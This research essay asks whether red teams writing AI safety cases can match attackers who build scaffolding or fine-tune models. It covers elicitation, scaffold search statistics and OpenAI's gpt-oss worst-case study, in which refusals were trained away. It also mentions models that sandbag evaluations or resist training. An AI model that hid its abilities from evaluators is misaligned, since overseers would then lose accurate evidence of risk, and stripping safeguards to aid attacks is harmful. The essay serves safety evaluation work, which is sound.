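# Can a red team match attackers who build AI scaffolding to find harmful strategies?

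## What a red team has to show in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Builders of nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars write safety cases before major decisions, usually whether to build, license or deploy something. A reviewer examines the argument, and a regulator or board of directors decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, firms had mostly assured safety by following design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

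A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In a sketch that Buhl and colleagues give for an AI system, this means a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and how. Arguments break the objective down into smaller claims, and evidence supports those claims. The developer bears the burden of proof, because reviewers presume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Critics think safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works.

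Safety cases have recently become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas (Feakins 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Much of the thinking about what they should contain goes back to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024), which sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. It illustrates them with reasons to think a diamond is safe from a suspected robber: he is an infant who cannot walk (inability), he is in jail (control), he is not a thief (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is safe (deference). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a version of this hierarchy.

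The relevant argument here is the inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even with no safeguards. The developer has to show that nobody could cause a catastrophe with the system even if it had no monitoring or restrictions and anyone could download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this the simplest and best understood argument, and note that developers at the time largely relied on it, whether or not they said so. But it works only while systems lack dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues rate it weak on scalability because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some. Developers have already run into this problem in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International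 AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Developers still argue this way for less capable systems. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the cyber risk of the company's Beam model as "Limited", in line with tests by an outside evaluator, Irregular. Irregular found that Beam could give skilled operators some help on narrow tasks but did not show the autonomy needed to plan and execute a realistic cyber operation.

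### Six claims and one attack

The inability argument of Clymer and colleagues consists of six claims, all of which must hold. An example adapted from the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues illustrates them. A person with some technical background but no security training (a "technical non-expert" in the template) wants to break into a water company's network with the help of an AI model. The developer wants to argue that the model would make no dangerous difference, which in the template means that it would not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

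The first claim is that a red team has identified the strategies an attacker could pursue. A red team is a group of people, often aided by AI, who stand in for attackers and look for ways to cause harm with the system. Its list should include everything the water company's attacker might try, such as asking the model for step-by-step instructions, pasting in some of the company's code and asking for flaws, or connecting the model to hacking tools and leaving it to work alone. To support an inability argument, the red team also has to think each plan through to the damage it would cause, which is more than most red-teaming does today. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes exercises that end as soon as harmful text appears, so they don't show whether a user could do anything with the text.

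Nobody can responsibly test the model on a working water company. The red team therefore designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that failing them implies the system cannot carry out the dangerous strategy. Goemans and colleagues propose capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests the discovery of vulnerabilities and another tests their exploitation. For comparison, evaluators should also measure how far non-experts and apprentices get with only internet search. The safety argument fails if a model can fail the exercises and still help with the break-in. It is less serious if a harmless model passes them, because the developer is then only more cautious than necessary.

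Next, the model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts its weights towards a particular kind of task. Failure without fine-tuning is weak evidence, because models sometimes do far better with a careful prompt, and a more advanced model might hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The red teamers therefore solve the tasks themselves, record their solutions and train the model to imitate them. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

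Fine-tuning makes the argument stronger only if it works, which the developer has to defend as a separate claim. Getting a model to show its full ability, by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning, is called elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines it as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in deployment, which is a demanding standard. Clymer and colleagues list several ways fine-tuning can fall short of it. The model might be able to solve the exercises in a way very different from the human demonstrations. The optimisation might fail, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. They add that researchers do not yet understand well when the method can be trusted. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls elicitation "part science,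 part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

The inability also has to last through what Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window, the period during which the system operates in its stated setting. Extending the window would require regulators to reassess the system. A model that keeps learning from its users might pick up steps in a break-in that it did not know when it was tested. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model on intrusion techniques. The developer can address these risks by retesting during deployment or by forecasting how far the system's abilities might rise.

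The last claim is that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users, and with the AI systems themselves, at finding strategies. To support it, a developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. The AI system might also devise a harmful plan that no person had thought of, so the developer should test how well it plans. Clymer and colleagues say that red teams will inevitably miss some threats.

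### What one missed strategy does to the argument

Suppose the red team listed forty ways into the water company's network, the proxy tasks matched all of them, fine-tuning drew out all the ability the model had, and the model still failed every task. The developer would then know that the model cannot carry out any of the forty, but the safety case depends on the claim that it cannot carry out any strategy an attacker will find.

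The safety case concludes that the model fails at every strategy attackers would use, but the tests only show that it fails at the strategies the red team tried. If attackers have one workable strategy that the red team didn't try, the conclusion is false even though every test result is correct. Repeating the tests more carefully would not expose the error, because none of them covers the missing strategy. For example, an attacker might set several copies of the model to work together, with one mapping the network, another writing attack code, and a third trying the code on a copy of the target company's software. A red team that only used the model in single conversations would not have tested this strategy.

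For a red team to be "sufficiently competitive", the best strategy it finds has to be about as good as the best one attackers will find. It doesn't have to find every strategy. Missing one that the model would have failed at anyway doesn't weaken the argument. Missing one that works doesn't either, as long as the red team found another that works equally well, because the developer would then already know that the system was dangerous.

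Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" routes to harm, the ones that demand the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot help even there, it is unlikely to help with anything harder, so its failure on a few tasks is evidence that many untested strategies would fail too. This approach is sensible, but it depends on ranking the routes correctly, and what is easy for a model depends partly on the tools around it. A break-in that is too long for a chatbot could be manageable for the same model inside a program that lets it try a thousand times. Goemans and colleagues leave open questions such as "Have we identified all relevant risk models?", and they suspect that coping with such uncertainty is the core challenge for AI safety cases.

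One successful demonstration is enough to prove that a system is dangerous, but how much a failed search shows depends on how good the search was. Bengio and colleagues caution that when a red team finds no risks, it does not follow that the risks are low, and that results can change with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Developers tend to report the amount of effort rather than the quality of the search. Reflection, for example, reports 1,000 hours of red-teaming with one outside firm, Handshake, and 500 with another, Mercor, over harms that range from biological weapons to cyber offence. Such figures are useful, but on their own they cannot show that a red team was competitive with attackers, because that would require an estimate of the attackers' hours and skill.

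### Scaffolding

The copies of the model working together in the example above are a form of scaffolding, which is software around a model that supplies tools, memory, planning steps or several cooperating copies, without changing its weights. A simpler form is a loop. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. In a loop, a short program sends the model a goal, such as finding out which machines on a network respond. The program runs the command that the model writes in reply on a real computer, pastes the result into the next message and prompts it for another command. If a command fails, the model receives the error message and can try something different. The loop continues until the job is done or the budget runs out. The same model may now be able to probe a network, pick out a machine with old software on it and make twenty attempts at a known flaw, while the novice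 does little more than start the program.

Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it requires either a copy of them or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. A better base model requires a new training run, which only a few companies can afford. Writing scaffolding requires only access to an existing model, some programming skill and money to run the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, group scaffolding, tools and narrow fine-tuning together as "systems gain", to distinguish them from progress in the base model. That grouping suits their purpose, but a red team has reason to treat scaffolding and fine-tuning separately. The inability argument relies on fine-tuning as its main evidence that the tests reached the model's ceiling, but fine-tuning a model inside a crude loop shows only what it can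 do in that loop. Irregular was careful to say that Beam did not materially alter the threat landscape "in its tested form", which an attacker can change.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team "will likely not identify the best scaffolding for a given task". They write that advances in scaffolding had already substantially improved the abilities of language models, and they expected more such advances. Their example is chain-of-thought, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. They describe two ways a developer could still support the argument.

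One option is to argue that later gains from scaffolding will be too small to matter. This requires a margin of safety between the system's measured ability and the ability at which it becomes dangerous. The model would have to fail at much easier versions of the water-company attack as well as the attack itself. The developer would then have to compare the margin with the likely gains from scaffolding, which researchers sometimes express as a compute-equivalent gain (how many times more training compute would bring the same improvement).

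The other way is to monitor progress in scaffolding and reassess the system as new methods appear. This works only while the weights are secure, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that other people have copied. A developer who relies on monitoring therefore loses the appeal of an inability argument, which is that it would hold even for a model anyone could download.

Redwood Research holds that a red team need only be a "bounding adversary", one at least as dangerous as the likely attackers. Goemans and colleagues (2026) argue that testing before release is not enough on its own, because developers cannot foresee everything that others will build around their models.

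## Why the best scaffolding is hard to find

Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably miss the best scaffolding, and the reasons are easier to see if one treats scaffolding as a search problem. Take a model, a task such as the break-in at the water company, and a design S for the software around the model. S bundles many choices together: the wording of the prompts, the tools, what the model keeps in memory, how many attempts it gets, how it checks its work, and how several copies divide the labour. The searcher wants the best design, S*:

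S* = arg max P(the model succeeds at the task with design S)

"Arg max" means the design that maximizes the probability P. *AdaptFlow* (2025) defines automated workflow design in almost the same way, except that it averages success over a range of tasks. An attacker only needs a design that works on this company's network, even if it fails on every other company's.

### Too many designs to try

In *AdaptFlow*, each candidate scaffold is a computer program, so the search space contains every program someone could write around the model. Even just six design choices with ten options each give a million possible designs.

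The choices interact, so a red team can't reliably find the best scaffolding by settling the best prompt, then the best tools, and so on. If the choices were independent, that approach would work and take only sixty tests. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on school arithmetic problems. Unaided, it solved 3.3% of them. Showing it eight solved problems raised this to 8.1%, and asking it to think step by step raised it to 19.0%. Showing it eight examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 44.3%, a gain of 41 points, which is twice the sum of the two separate gains. A red team that tried plain examples first might have dropped examples because the gain was small, and so missed the combination that worked best.

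Small changes in wording can also affect accuracy. A later version of GPT-3 was right 57.5% of the time when its answer began with "Let's think" and 78.7% of the time when it began with "Let's think step by step". The longer phrase lowered the model's score on a set of common-sense questions, so what a red team learns on one task may mislead it on another.

Results don't carry over reliably between models either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents (a model plus its scaffolding) improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they swapped in a larger model, one agent gained more than twice as much as the other two, but the difference no longer stood out when they scored the results on flights from a later year.

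The appendix to *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source agents, all running the same model, on 300 software bugs. The best agent fixed 147 bugs, while 184 were fixed by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. *ReCreate* interprets this as evidence that each design can solve different problems, but luck may explain some of the extra bugs that the other designs fixed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found a similar spread across repeated runs of the same agent. One agent fixed 34.4% of bugs on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five.

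### Telling a better design from a lucky one

Suppose a red team tests a scaffolding design on 50 exercises and the model solves 60% of them. A second test of the same design could easily give a different figure, because a model rarely does the same thing twice. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points.

Now a second design scores 65%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 10 points, twice the 5-point lead. If the second design really is 5 points better, it will score higher in about seven out of ten comparisons of this size, compared with five out of ten by chance.

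Researchers usually ask for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in one comparison out of twenty. For a 5-point difference to reach that mark, the number of independent runs of each design has to be

n = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 740

Even with 740 runs of each design, a test detects a true 5-point advantage only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. Detecting it four times in five takes about 1,500 runs of each design. Running both designs on the same exercises helps, because a hard exercise lowers both scores, but the model's results still vary from run to run.

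Comparing 100 designs at 740 runs each takes 74,000 runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka projected that each run of their flight-delay job would cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another on the same model. At those prices, the search would cost about $6,000 to $138,000. A large developer could afford that for one task, but would find it harder for each of forty routes into the water company, or for attempts that each take a day. *AgentSwift* (2025) calls the cost of evaluation in this kind of search "prohibitively high" and notes that most automated methods search only part of the design, such as the prompts.

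In practice people settle for far fewer runs. *MLExpert* (2026) used a program to search for scaffolding around a small model, and gave each candidate 90 attempts (30 competition maths problems, three times each). At success rates near 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The experimenters then tested the winning design on problems from other years, so lucky selection didn't inflate its reported score, but luck could still have affected which design won.

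In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 "skills", which are written instructions that an agent reads before it starts, and tested them on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Choosing the better of two skills based on one run was correct 49.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models that read the full record of each run did no better.

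The researchers also tracked two search methods over several rounds on the same benchmark. The scores recorded during the searches rose by 7 to 9 points. When they re-ran the same designs, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points, so each round had mostly selected designs that scored well by chance.

A red team cannot avoid this problem by looking up the best design in the literature. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench comes first in a table with one run per method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. They note that searches make steadier progress when a program can score each candidate exactly, as when optimizing code for speed. Parts of a cyber attack can be scored this way, because an exploit either gives access to the machine or doesn't, so noise may hamper a search for intrusion tools less than these figures suggest.

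### Searching on a stand-in

The red team cannot run the real attack, so it has to look for the design that scores highest on the proxy tasks, which may not be the one that works best in the real attack. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains that researchers had reported from automated search on twelve benchmarks. They added the one sentence that seemed most responsible for each gain to the original agent. That sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain, typically by exploiting a quirk in the test, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. Once they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

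Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saw the same thing on a smaller scale. In one of their experiments, 10 of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules about which data the agent could use.

Errors like these make a design look better than it is, which on its own would only make a red team too cautious. Discarding a useful design is what weakens the safety case. Scaffolding that keeps a model on course for several days, or helps it map an unfamiliar network, may add nothing on a two-hour exercise, so a red team that goes by the scores will drop it.

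An attacker can test scaffolding on something much closer to the real task than a red team can. An attacker targeting a water company, for example, can buy the control software the company uses and practise on a copy. He can eventually try the company's network itself, though every live attempt risks detection.

### A hundred searchers and ten thousand

Once a model is public, many people may be building scaffolding for it at the same time. Suppose the quality of designs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a red team tries 100 designs, the best will on average be 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above the mean. If outsiders try 10,000 in total, their best will on average be about 19 points above the mean, which is less than 7 points better than the red team's best after a hundred times as many attempts.

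That is fairly good news for the red team, but the calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that extreme designs are as rare as a bell curve implies (statisticians call this thin tails), and that searchers recognise the best design when they find it.

The attempts on each side are probably not independent. Ten thousand outsiders who all copy one popular framework have made far fewer than ten thousand independent attempts, which narrows the gap between them and the red team. But the red team's members also share assumptions. If those assumptions account for half of the variance in quality, the best of the team's 100 designs will on average be only about 9 points above the mean.

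Rare designs that score unusually high matter most. Suppose one design in 5,000 uses a trick that adds 40 points. A red team that tries 100 designs has a 2% chance of finding it, while outsiders who try 10,000 have an 86% chance. The gap between them is then most likely about 30 points, compared with 7 if the trick didn't exist. It is less than 40 because the red team's best ordinary design is already 12.5 points above the mean. The red team's results would not show that it had missed anything, because the scores of 100 designs without the trick look like an ordinary bell curve.

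Noisy scores make the best design hard to recognise. Suppose the red team scores each of its 100 candidates on 50 exercises, with the 7-point error worked out above. The top-scoring candidate will appear to be about 21 points above the mean, but its true advantage will average about 7. Outsiders face the same noise if they pool their results to choose a winner, but they don't have to choose one. If thousands of attackers each use their own design, the attacker with the best one can succeed without anyone knowing it was the best.

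### What a failed search proves

No number of failed designs proves that a model cannot do something, because the next one might work. *NN Inner Monologue*, a reference page on step-by-step prompting, states that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

If a design fails all 300 trials, its true success rate is probably below 1%, since a design with a 1% rate would do that only about one time in twenty. But an attacker who can run a 1% design a thousand times should expect ten successes. The 300 failures also provide little evidence about other designs, and they may not provide much about the model either if a bug in the scaffolding cut off half of the instructions.

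To draw a conclusion about all designs, the developer has to judge how likely the search was to find a workable one if it existed. Suppose the reviewers of a safety case initially think there is an even chance that such a design exists. If the red team's search had a 90% chance of finding an existing design, its failure lowers their estimate to about 9%. If the search had a 10% chance, the same test results lower the estimate only to about 47%.

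### The late discovery of chain-of-thought prompting

The history of chain-of-thought prompting shows how much a search can miss. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that models scored much higher on maths problems when they were first given a few solved problems with the reasoning written out. Andy Matuschak points out in his notes on *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper had come out 19 months earlier. A public model had turned out to be much more capable than people thought, which he takes as a sign that reliable evaluation before release may not be possible.

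In tests by Kojima and colleagues, the original GPT-3 scored about 8% on arithmetic problems when shown ordinary solved examples, but it was capable of 44%. An evaluator in 2020 who used such examples, the standard method at the time, would have reported the lower score in good faith.

The actual delay was shorter than nineteen months, though. *NN Inner Monologue* traces the discovery to July 2020, when players of AI Dungeon 2, a text game built on GPT-3, and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found that the model could do sums it normally got wrong if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. One experimenter, commenting on an early post on the subject, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, wrote that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and recalled almost quitting several times. Academic groups then rediscovered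 the method more than once before Wei and colleagues measured it, and the single sentence that Kojima and colleagues tested came later still.

Whichever date is right, step-by-step reasoning was discovered after the model's release, and nobody had predicted it. This is only one case, and it involved arithmetic rather than attacks. Any competent red team now tries the method first, and developers train models to use it unprompted, so it won't be a surprise again. But a red team in early 2020 could not have planned to test it, just as a red team today cannot plan to test whatever users discover next.

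### What limits the search

Further searching does bring smaller gains. After the step-by-step sentence became known, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a better wording. On arithmetic problems, the original sentence had raised a later GPT-3 model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%, and the best new wording raised it to 82.0%. On a harder set, the original sentence had raised the model's score from 10.4% to 40.7%, and the new wording raised it to 43.0%.

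The bell curve behaves similarly. Going from 100 designs to 10,000 would add nearly 7 points, and going from 10,000 to a million would add only about 5 more.

This is most true of variations on one idea. A different idea can start a new round of gains, and people can combine ideas. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that researchers had often combined several such improvements for extra benefit, but they left open how much the combinations could add in total.

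The base model sets a firmer limit on how much scaffolding can help. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompts. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, the step-by-step sentence raised the score of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 1.5% to 2.3%.

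Scaffolding can turn a model that is mediocre at every step into one that usually finishes the job. Suppose a break-in takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all twenty in about one in a million attempts. If the scaffolding can detect a failed step and gives the model ten tries at each, the chance of success rises to 98%. This doesn't work if one step is beyond both the model and its tools, because more tries won't help, or if failures go unnoticed. A failed login is obvious at once, but a wrong guess about which pump matters may not be discovered until the attack is over.

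An inability argument is therefore stronger when the developer can name a step that the model never completes in any scaffold design, and can explain why no ordinary tool could do that step instead. Even then, the finding applies only to that model. For example, a red team that found that step-by-step prompting didn't help the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have been wrong to conclude the same about the 175-billion-parameter version.

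## The view that a red team need only match likely attackers

If a red team misses the best scaffolding, that doesn't weaken a safety case as long as the attackers miss it too. Redwood Research bases its account of elicitation against human attackers on this point. The developer has to show that the testers are at least as capable as the likely attackers, but doesn't have to estimate how good the best possible scaffolding is.

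Redwood Research distinguishes between two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get out of a model through scaffolding, fine-tuning or other work on it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something it encounters after release unlocks behaviour it hadn't shown in testing, which is the worry with a model that might be sandbagging. The two use much the same techniques. Attackers who build scaffolding are a human-bounding problem, which Redwood Research considers fairly straightforward as long as the deployment doesn't change.

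The developer tests with a bounding adversary, a stand-in at least as dangerous as the real attacker. Suppose the real attacker is the technical non-expert from the water-company example, working alone for a month. The developer could give the same model and the same amount of time to ten professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. They don't have to guess what he would try, because if they can't get useful help from the model with a break-in, he probably can't either.

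This comparison is valid only while both sides have the means they had during the test. Redwood Research calls a deployment stationary when the model and its environment stay fixed. Real deployments change because other people keep publishing better ways to scaffold and fine-tune models. A novice in June may have a framework that nobody had in March. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably cannot find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer can instead treat the deployment as a series of stationary periods and repeat the tests as methods improve, as long as the weights stay secure.

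### A hundred contractors against lone attackers

Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers these terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled.

Many more than 100 people build scaffolding for a popular model, and Redwood Research concedes that the contractors are less competent than the open-source community as a whole. It replies that the community publishes its methods. The red team can read the same research as a lone attacker, so new publications don't put him ahead. The comparison then depends on the labour and skill that each side adds.

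In the earlier example, the red team had only a 2% chance of finding the rare trick. Outsiders were far more likely to find it, but few of them are attackers. If the attackers try 20 designs between them, their chance of finding it is 0.4%, a fifth of the red team's. The other outsiders will probably find the trick, and once they publish it, both sides can use it.

Timing weakens the reply somewhat. An attacker can download a new design the day it appears, but the red team has to notice it, adapt it to the proxy tasks and rerun the tests. Until then, the attacker has better scaffolding than the safety case assumed. Sharing the same literature therefore lets the red team match attackers only if the developer retests quickly or the improvement is small.

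Head counts also don't show how each side spends its time. A hundred contractors who cover forty routes into the water company have two or three people on each, and they may also have to test for biological weapons risks. The attacker needs only one route. Someone who used to maintain the company's pumps could know more about that route than any of the contractors. The developer can hire a pump engineer too, but only if it has thought of that route.

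### More effort for stronger attackers

A lone terrorist is one of the easier attackers for a red team to outmatch. The attackers that Goemans and colleagues consider range from non-technical novices to well-resourced nation states, so in their cyber template the amount of elicitation depends on the attacker. The developer has to show that its evaluation did not suffer from under-elicitation, where a test gets less out of a model than an attacker could. The two possible causes are sandbagging and evaluators not trying hard enough. Goemans and colleagues call the second prosaic under-elicitation.

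Limited effort may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. The most demanding standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, which combines careful prompting, tools such as a web browser, agent scaffolding and fine-tuning on specialised data. Evaluators keep improving all of these on practice exercises, separate from the final test, until they no longer see spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.

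A novice can run an agent without knowing how it works, and by Redwood Research's own argument, anyone can use scaffolding that experts have published. Even light elicitation meant to match novices should therefore include the best agents that are free to download.

A lot also depends on which failures count as spurious. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators should fix such failures and rerun the task, even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.

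A real failure has no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea, or lose track of something it learned earlier in a long task. Evaluators should try to fix these failures on the practice exercises, but any that remain in the final test count as evidence that the model can't do the task.

Other failures are hard to fix across all tasks, because a fix that helps with one task hurts on another. For example, checking every step may use up an agent's budget, but checking less may lead to more mistakes. An attacker with a single target only has to get the balance right for that target, so a cautious evaluator would treat these failures as repairable too.

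Diminishing returns are a weaker sign than they seem, because evaluators who stop finding improvements may just have run out of ideas. They can check this by giving the model to another team and seeing whether that team does much better. Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to watch public leaderboards, code repositories and preprints for methods they have missed, and to give independent reviewers their documentation and the transcripts of individual runs.

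### OpenAI's attempt to act as the attacker

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build a model like it from scratch.

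The company wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals of such requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

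For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist data. In early experiments, it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. It still scored below the experts' 54% on the main test of this skill. On the team's four biology benchmarks, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average.

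For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, giving it hacking tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing the solutions. Its score on professional-level exercises kept out of the training rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that score 3 percentage points below o3's. The team also tested whether the model could carry out an operation from start to finish on five emulated networks. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports no successes even with them.

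They also tried other ways to get more out of the model. Fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions, or having it choose the best of several possible next actions, added at most four points. To estimate how much an attacker could gain by simply trying again, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of exercises that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. Attempts would be fully independent if α were 1, while at 0.5, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve implies that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

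Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker may be able to make this many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. Having to make them on a live system would probably deter anyone who wants to remain undetected. But an attacker who practises on a copy of the target's software may need only a few live attempts.

The study gives a better upper bound on what attackers could do in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, the High level concerns help for novices, and the red team was far stronger than a novice. Novices don't have OpenAI's training methods, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. In cybersecurity, they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers, and a state could match a seven-figure budget.

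The cyber model's failures also raise doubts about whether the team had reached its limit. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, struggled to format tool calls and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues classify these as failures of general agentic ability (working through a long task alone), which OpenAI had already trained extensively. But some of them look spurious, because a scaffold could remind the model of the time limits, correct badly formatted commands and tell it to continue when it gave up early.

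The team put most of its effort into fine-tuning the model and only briefly investigated scaffolding. Wallace and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, and cite earlier work in which scaffolds that delegate parts of a task to subagents improved performance. The study is therefore better evidence about attackers who fine-tune the model than about attackers who build scaffolding around it.

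### What attackers have and testers lack

The reply about shared research fails if an attacker has a method that nobody has published. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false despite its evidence. They suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. This works if secret improvements are modest, but a developer can't measure how much unseen methods would help. Developers also have unpublished methods. OpenAI used its most effective internal techniques to train gpt-oss, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have anything as good. But the study relied on basic tools for scaffolding, so it had no similar advantage there.

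States may also have private data, such as an intelligence agency's secret database of software flaws. A model trained on that data might do better than one trained on the material that evaluators have. OpenAI's training exercises, for example, included no real-world zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Goemans and colleagues again recommend conservative thresholds, and they suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities where governments keep attack methods secret.

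Such an authority could test the model with its own data and tell the developer only the result. Without that help, the developer has to guess how much the data would add, and so can't be sure which threshold is conservative enough. The developer could limit its claim to attackers below the level of a state. That claim would be easier to defend, but the safety case would then leave out the most capable attackers.

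Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't buy stolen passwords, for example. They can still use proxy tasks for the steps an attack depends on, as Wallace and colleagues did in most of their evaluations. Because their emulated networks are simpler than real corporate ones, the researchers treat a model's poor performance on them as a strong sign that it lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack on its own.

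A tester can also give the model what a criminal would have obtained illegally. Some versions of OpenAI's network exercises include a rough plan or part of the solution, and a tester could supply a working password in the same way. This covers illegal steps the red team has thought of, but it can't reproduce what an attacker learns from being inside the real network.

### Reasons to stop early

Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure to release a model could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and could also affect their judgement of when returns have diminished. A determined attacker has no such reason to stop. Goemans and colleagues propose outside validation as a remedy, and OpenAI asked outside experts to review its study of gpt-oss.

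One of the reviewers was METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it implemented nine of them, but METR's table shows eight, including five of the seven about elicitation. The review led OpenAI to add training data on faulty protocols and to rerun a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated the models. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations.

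The review had limits, however. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which would exclude a long search for better scaffolding. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its report. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to a confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

The reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined three that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to run every evaluation with best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several candidates and the software keeps the best. OpenAI had tried a version in its cyber tests and expected little further gain from a full rerun.

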